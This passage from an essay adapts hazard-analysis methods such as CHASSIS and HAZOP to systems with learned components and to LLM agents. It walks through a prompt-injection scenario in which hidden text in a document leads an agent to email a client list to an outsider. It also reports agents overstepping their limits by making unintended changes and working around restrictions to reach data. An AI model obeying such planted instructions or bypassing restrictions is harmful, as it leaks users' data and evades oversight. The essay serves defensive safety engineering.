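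The reachability scale rates how easily an attacker can reach a system through its network, which was reasonable for the industrial equipment of 2014. For a learned component, it matters more who can influence the inputs, and anyone in view of a camera can influence what it records. The scale could be reworded so that 1 means the attacker has to get into a closed site, 2 means the attacker needs access to a private network or a restricted area, and 3 means any member of the public can affect the input. The pattern would then score 9. But every camera facing a street would get a 3, so reachability would no longer help to compare detectors that use such cameras. It would still separate attacks at the roadside from attacks on the training pipeline.

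Unusualness has a similar weakness. If the manufacturer designed its own network and kept it secret, the grade would drop from 3 to 1 and the total from 9 to 7. Secrecy probably helps, but this reduction may be too large, since an attacker can buy the car and experiment on it. The credit-scoring experiment shows that an attacker can sometimes copy a model by sending it enough queries.

The capabilities grade can even lower the total when an attack becomes easier. A person who downloads a finished pattern and prints it needs no skill, so a team might give this attacker a 1. The total then falls from 9 to 8, although many more people could carry out the attack. SAHARA handles this better because it rates the skill an attack requires and gives the finished pattern its highest security level. An FMVEA team could get a similar result by grading the attacker's capabilities relative to what the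 attack requires.

The score also combines how likely someone is to try the attack with how likely it is to work, which a team could assess separately for a learned component. The first is guesswork, but the manufacturer could measure the second by printing some known patterns, photographing people beside them and counting how many the detector misses. If it normally misses 7% of pedestrians but misses 60% (an invented figure) of those beside a pattern, the team can enter both percentages in the table. Rows 1 and 2 would then each have a number in the same unit, which the attack score can't provide.

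## Applying CHASSIS to systems with learned components

A CHASSIS team starts from use cases, so it doesn't have to analyze the inside of a neural network. The use case "The car brakes for a pedestrian" is the same whether a programmer wrote the detector or a training algorithm produced it. For much the same reason, Torkildson expected CHASSIS to work better than FMVEA on systems that learn. However, no published study appears to have tested this by applying CHASSIS to a learned component.

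The most closely related work adapts the HAZOP step in CHASSIS's second stage, where engineers apply guide words to the use cases. Several groups have changed the guide words to suit learned components, usually applying them to the data that passes between parts of a system. CHASSIS sequence diagrams show that data as arrows, so a CHASSIS team could use most of these groups' results directly.

### A golf cart and its camera

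The TIGARS project studied a modified golf cart, intended as a taxi on private property, that detects obstacles and controls its own speed. A neural network recognises people and vehicles in the camera images, while a stereo camera and a lidar (a laser scanner) measure distances. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a "security-informed" HAZOP of the cart.

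In its general form, their method adds security guide words to the usual ones and brings security experts into the team. For the cart, the team kept the standard guide words for data flows and data values, and added malicious acts to the possible causes. It concentrated on the connections to and from the learned parts, such as object detection and the fusion of data from different sensors. The published extract covers one deviation:

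| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guide word | No action (data flow) |
| Deviation | No image from the camera |
| Causes | Hardware failure; tampering with the lens |
| Hazard | The cart makes needless safety stops |
| Mitigations | Cross-check with the lidar; checks before the test |
| Recommendations | Diagnostics for a lost camera feed and for poor image quality |

CHASSIS uses misactors to list faults such as a broken camera beside attacks such as a tampered lens. A CHASSIS team would also describe the attacker, whereas the TIGARS team assumed that every attacker is sophisticated and knows the system well, because anyone can buy a vehicle with the system and practise on it. This cautious assumption saves time, but it leaves the team no way to separate easy attacks from hard ones.

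Neither cause in the table is specific to machine learning, since a lost image would make a conventional program fail too. In the project's laboratory tests, however, the cart ran on rollers in front of a panel printed with the back of a car, and the network often labelled the whole panel a "bed". Bloomfield and colleagues attributed this to the white space around the printed car and to the network's training images. The cart also sometimes braked for a stationary object at a safe distance. This is the hazard in the table, but it occurred while images were arriving and nobody had touched the lens.

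The tests also showed that the lidar, which was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, sometimes missed an obstacle there or measured the distance wrongly. A HAZOP table can list a mitigation even when no one knows how well it works.

### Three levels of an underwater robot

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) analysed the learned component in more detail in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Their method, HILLS, divides the system into three levels and applies HAZOP to each. Their example is an underwater robot that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock.

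| Level | What the team examines | Sample deviation | Possible cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Users, hardware and data transmission | No action | No data from a sensor | The current pushes the robot off course |
| ML lifecycle | The steps from data collection to deployment | Wrong label | An annotator makes a mistake | Low prediction accuracy |
| Inner ML | Groups of layers in the network | Wrong feature extraction | Someone chose unsuitable settings | Wrong outputs |

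Qi and colleagues call the problems at the two lower levels "latent" hazards because they can't cause an accident until they affect the hardware. They also gave some old guide words new meanings and added five of their own. The examples for the pedestrian detector are illustrative:

| Guide word | Meaning in HILLS | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Part of (redefined) | Incomplete structure, definition or setting | The labelling instructions don't mention people in wheelchairs |
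| Less (redefined) | A smaller amount of data | Few images show people at dusk |
| Wrong | Wrong setting or value | An annotator draws the box around a lamp post |
| Invalid | Invalid data, possibly in conflict with another component | The detector reports a position outside the image |
| Incomplete | Incomplete value | The lower half of an image is missing |
| Perturbed | An outside attacker has altered the data | Someone edits the stored training images |
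| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data | An image is too dark to tell whether anyone is there |

"Incapable" is a clumsy word but probably the most useful addition. A team might discard the images that its annotators can't label, and the training set would then lack the darkest scenes, where the detector most needs examples.

"Perturbed" is less helpful because it describes who caused a deviation, while the other words describe what is different. A CHASSIS team would do better to use "wrong" for every bad label and show the attacker and the tired annotator as separate misactors.

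Unlike CHASSIS, HILLS also has a rule for linking deviations across levels. If the same guide word appears at two levels, the team asks whether one deviation causes the other. For example, "no localisation", meaning that the robot has lost its position, might be connected with "no action". But a deviation at one level often causes a deviation with a different guide word at a higher level. Training on a *wrong* label can cause a detector to give *no* report of a pedestrian, so that the driver brakes *late*. Qi and colleagues admit that experts choose guide words subjectively and that the rule works only if they choose identical ones.

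As an alternative, Qi and colleagues sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that connects threats, causes and mitigations with conditional probabilities. Its probabilities are illustrative, and experts would have to supply the real ones. Qi and colleagues leave open how to do this in practice.

The inner level of HILLS was the least useful. Its published rows trace errors to settings such as the learning rate or the size of a filter, and list results such as "wrong outputs", so a reader can't tell whether the robot will overlook a dock or see one that isn't there. HILLS lets a team stop at a higher level once it has found and mitigated all the hazards, and a CHASSIS team would rarely have reason to go below the training pipeline.

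### Newer guide words

Work since then has mostly adapted HAZOP to particular kinds of system. Molloy and McDermid chose guide words for perception that cover environmental effects as well as the learned component's errors, and tried them on part of a road vehicle. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer systems, and reinterprets its guide words for a robot's sensing, decisions and movements. HAZOP is also still used for security. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applies the standard guide words to the controls of a dam's spillway gates.

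Slides from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE (2025), propose "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" as guide words for AI, with a note that the slides don't necessarily reflect HSE policy. "Overconfidence" covers a failure that the existing guide words miss. A detector that wrongly reports an empty road sends the same answer whether its confidence is 51% or 99%, but braking logic that also received the percentage could treat the 51% answer more cautiously. "Drift" prompts a team to consider gradual changes, such as in what people wear, which a use case written once before release can easily leave out.

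Two other variants are closer to CHASSIS because they deal with people. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) combines HAZOP with UML, which includes use case and sequence diagrams. *EHAZOP* (2024) looks for ethical hazards in an assistive robot by comparing its behaviour with what the user expects. One of its prompts is to consider what would happen if the robot performed a function with less autonomy than the user expects.

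Expectations may become more important as systems become more general. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that "deviation" works for conventional systems because their scope is narrow enough for engineers to say what the system is deviating from. Unlike a pedestrian detector, a general-purpose language model has no single fixed job, and McDermid and colleagues regard extending HAZOP to these models as an open research problem. They suggest starting from general ways models go wrong, such as meeting conditions unlike those in training, and asking what each would mean in a given application. For a self-driving car crossing from France into Germany, the question might be whether road signs have the same meaning and size.

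### One missed pedestrian, three causes

The example car with the pedestrian detector can show what CHASSIS would add. The following analysis is illustrative. The use case is "brake for a pedestrian":

1. A person steps into the road.
2. The camera sends an image to the detector.
3. The detector reports a pedestrian to the braking logic.
4. The braking logic judges that a collision is imminent and commands the brakes.
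5. The car stops.

The precondition is that the car is moving on a road where people may cross. The team also records the assumption that the driver is watching and can brake.

Applying the guide word "no" to step 3 gives the deviation "no report of a pedestrian" and the misuse case "the car does not brake for a person". The team then looks for causes and draws a harm sequence for each. The first red arrow in each diagram marks the point where normal behaviour ends:

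| Cause | Harm sequence | First red arrow |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker | Someone sticks a printed pattern beside the crossing; the camera records it correctly; the detector reports an empty road | From the attacker to the scene |
| A faulty camera | The camera keeps sending an old image of an empty road; the detector correctly reports that the image shows nobody | From the camera to the detector |
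| A passer-by in unusual clothing | Someone on the way to a carnival crosses in a large cardboard costume; the camera records the costume correctly; the detector reports an empty road | From the detector to the braking logic |

The attacker and the faulty camera are ordinary misactors. The passer-by is harder to classify, because this person doesn't want to hurt anyone, has made no mistake and is about to become the victim. CHASSIS does allow some misactors that are neither attackers nor faulty systems. The air-traffic engineers also counted a controller and a crew who pressed their radio buttons at the same time. Their employers could give them a new procedure, but nobody can train every pedestrian. A diagram that shows the passer-by as a misactor encourages the wrong remedy, such as a campaign for reflective clothing.

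A team could instead name the detector as the misactor and call it faulty. The sequence would then look right, but the word "faulty" suggests running a diagnostic check or replacing the part. A check would find nothing wrong, and a new copy of the same detector would make the same mistake.

It would be clearer to add a third type, a "neutral actor", whose normal behaviour or appearance leads to harm because the system can't handle it. The team would draw the neutral actor in black and connect it to a note on the detector listing what the detector can't do. Fog, low sun and the printed panel in the TIGARS laboratory could also be neutral actors.

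The team can compare remedies once all three causes are on one page. A check that the image is changing would detect the frozen camera but not the pattern or the costume. More varied training images should help with costumes, and perhaps a little with patterns. A second sensor that doesn't rely on the camera could help in all three cases.

Comparing remedies also exposes a conflict. Adding SMIRK's filter for unfamiliar images would reduce ghost braking. But a person in a cardboard costume is very unlike the training data, so the car might reject the image and fail to brake even if the detector has recognised a pedestrian. Weighing these measures against each other might lead to the following requirements:

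- The car shall have a way to detect a person in its path that doesn't depend on the camera image.
- If the car rejects an image while an object is in its path, it shall warn the driver at once.
- The test set shall include people whose outline clothing or luggage hides.

Each requirement needs numerical limits, including one on false alarms, before anyone can test it. The second requirement also depends on the driver watching, so the team should link it to that assumption. If the manufacturer later sells a version without an attentive driver, engineers can see from the link that a warning is no longer enough.

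### Instructions hidden in a document

CHASSIS suits AI agents better than detectors because so much of an agent's risk lies in the order of events. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change them and send emails. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues to explain, disclosing the appointment even though there is no attacker and each tool works correctly.

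*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) also reports that, across several studies of deployed systems, the critical failures came more from how the steps fitted together than from any single call to a model. Gradient Institute (2025) similarly argues that a system of several agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone.

A more serious case involves an attacker who never contacts the agent. Suppose a company's agent can read documents, look up clients and send email. The use case is "summarise a document", and the harm might unfold like this:

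1. An outsider emails a report to an employee. White text on its last page contains an instruction to send the client list to an outside address.
2. The employee asks the agent for a summary.
3. The agent reads the report, including the hidden text.
4. The agent looks up the client list.
5. The agent emails the list to the outsider.
6. The agent gives the employee an accurate summary.

The guide word "as well as" suits step 3, since the document delivers instructions as well as information. An FMVEA of the email tool would probably reveal little, because the tool sends an email when told to and the agent has permission to use it. The sequence shows that the danger comes from combining an untrusted document, private data and a way to send data out of the company. Doshi and colleagues cite a real case on the code-sharing site GitHub, where planted instructions led an agent to read private files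 and publish them.

The diagram also shows several places where the company could intervene. It could remove hidden text before step 3, deny the agent access to the client list at step 4 or stop the email at step 5. Stopping the email could become the requirement "after reading a document from outside the company, the agent shall not send client data to an outside address unless the user confirms it".

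Doshi and colleagues reach similar requirements with STPA instead of misuse cases. They list everyone the calendar agent affects, what each person values and how the agent could harm it. They then turn the requirements into rules that a separate program enforces each time the agent calls a tool. The program always blocks some actions and requires others, such as notifying every participant after a change. It allows safe actions and asks the user only about doubtful ones, because people who see too many requests stop reading them.

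The idea was checked on a formal model of the agent and its tools. Without the rules, the checking software quickly found a sequence in which private data leaked into an email. With the rules, it found no violation in any sequence up to the length it examined, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

Exhaustive search by software makes up for a weakness of CHASSIS. A sequence diagram shows one order of events, and an aircraft radio has only a few to draw. An agent may choose its next step as it runs, so a team that draws five sequences leaves out many others. It makes more sense to use the diagrams to find dangerous combinations, then have software search for other routes to them.

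CHASSIS could still help at the start, because it brings together people with different knowledge of the work. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that finding the right stakeholders and getting them to agree on requirements need more research. One tool in the survey uses an agent to ask a user follow-up questions about a planned system, but this refines only that user's wishes and would not have involved the colleagues who received the calendar agent's email.

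### When the agent is the misactor

An agent can also cause harm without hidden instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, all with minimal real-world impact, in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions to reach data.

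Use case diagrams separate the system from the actors who use it, but an agent belongs on both sides. The company installs it as part of the system, and it logs in, fills in forms and runs commands as an employee would. A team can deal with this by giving the agent its own column in the sequence diagram and drawing it as a possible misactor.

The profile that CHASSIS uses for misusers needs to change when the misuser is an AI agent. Knowing a human attacker's motive is useful, but analysts would mostly be guessing at an agent's motive, and they can design protection without knowing it. They could instead record the agent's task, the tools it can use, the permissions it holds and the obstacles it may meet. The obstacles are easy to forget because a normal use case describes only steps that succeed, such as a working login.

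The guide words "more" and "other than" suit harm caused by an agent doing something the user didn't ask for. An agent asked to update one program might update the whole operating system (more), or delete a file that was blocking the update (other than). It also helps if analysts reverse EHAZOP's prompt and ask what happens if the agent acts with more autonomy than the user expects.

Each cause still needs its own sequence. Suppose an agent deletes a shared folder. An outsider may have planted the instruction, or the software around the model may have cut off an error message that would have signalled the agent to stop. Or the user may have asked it to "clear up the old files", a reasonable but ambiguous request. In that case the user is a neutral actor, like the pedestrian in the costume.

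The most useful requirement covers all three causes. "The file server shall refuse deletion requests from the agent's account" would work whatever the agent does, provided that the agent can't use another account, whereas "The agent shall not delete shared folders" relies on the agent to obey. Doshi and colleagues likewise want a program independent of the agent to enforce its rules. However, the file server would also stop the agent from deleting a folder when the user wants it to.

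### How often, and what else

Misuse cases don't show how often a harm will occur. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 wears something that hides their outline, and the detector misses 20% of these people and 7% of everyone else. Among 5,000 pedestrians, it would miss one person because of clothing and about 350 people in ordinary clothes. The carnival costume makes a memorable misuse case, but on these invented figures the manufacturer should first find out why the detector misses so many people in ordinary clothes.

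A team needs other methods to get such figures. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses HAZOP to identify hazards and fault trees to calculate how component failures combine. The fault trees need a failure rate for the learned component, which has to come from testing under conditions like those on the road.

These rates can change with each release. In another TIGARS experiment, the researchers retrained a network that recognises malicious internet traffic. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but of the 170,603 test items, it got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. Similarly, a new detector in the example car could be better on average but worse at recognising people with umbrellas. The manufacturer could keep a set of test images for each misuse case and test the detector on all of them before sending out an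 update.

Analysts also cannot tell whether a set of misuse cases is complete. The use case "brake for a pedestrian" has five steps, so applying seven guide words to each gives 35 combinations, and a team can consider them all. But nobody could list every garment, pose and kind of weather that might cause just one of these, "no report of a pedestrian". *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* warns that the number of deviations explodes if analysts go into too much detail.

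Language models can produce more scenarios, but the quality and coverage of the scenarios matter more than their number. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that the most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet. Depending on the model, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense. People would still have to sort through them, and even a list of sensible scenarios could omit an important one.

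McDermid and colleagues suggest working in the other direction too, using the results of model tests, red teaming and field trials to find new kinds of deviation. In the golf cart example, hardly any team would have thought of a detector taking a car for a bed, but after the laboratory test, engineers could add this deviation to the analysis under "other than" and look for other objects that the detector confuses against a blank background.
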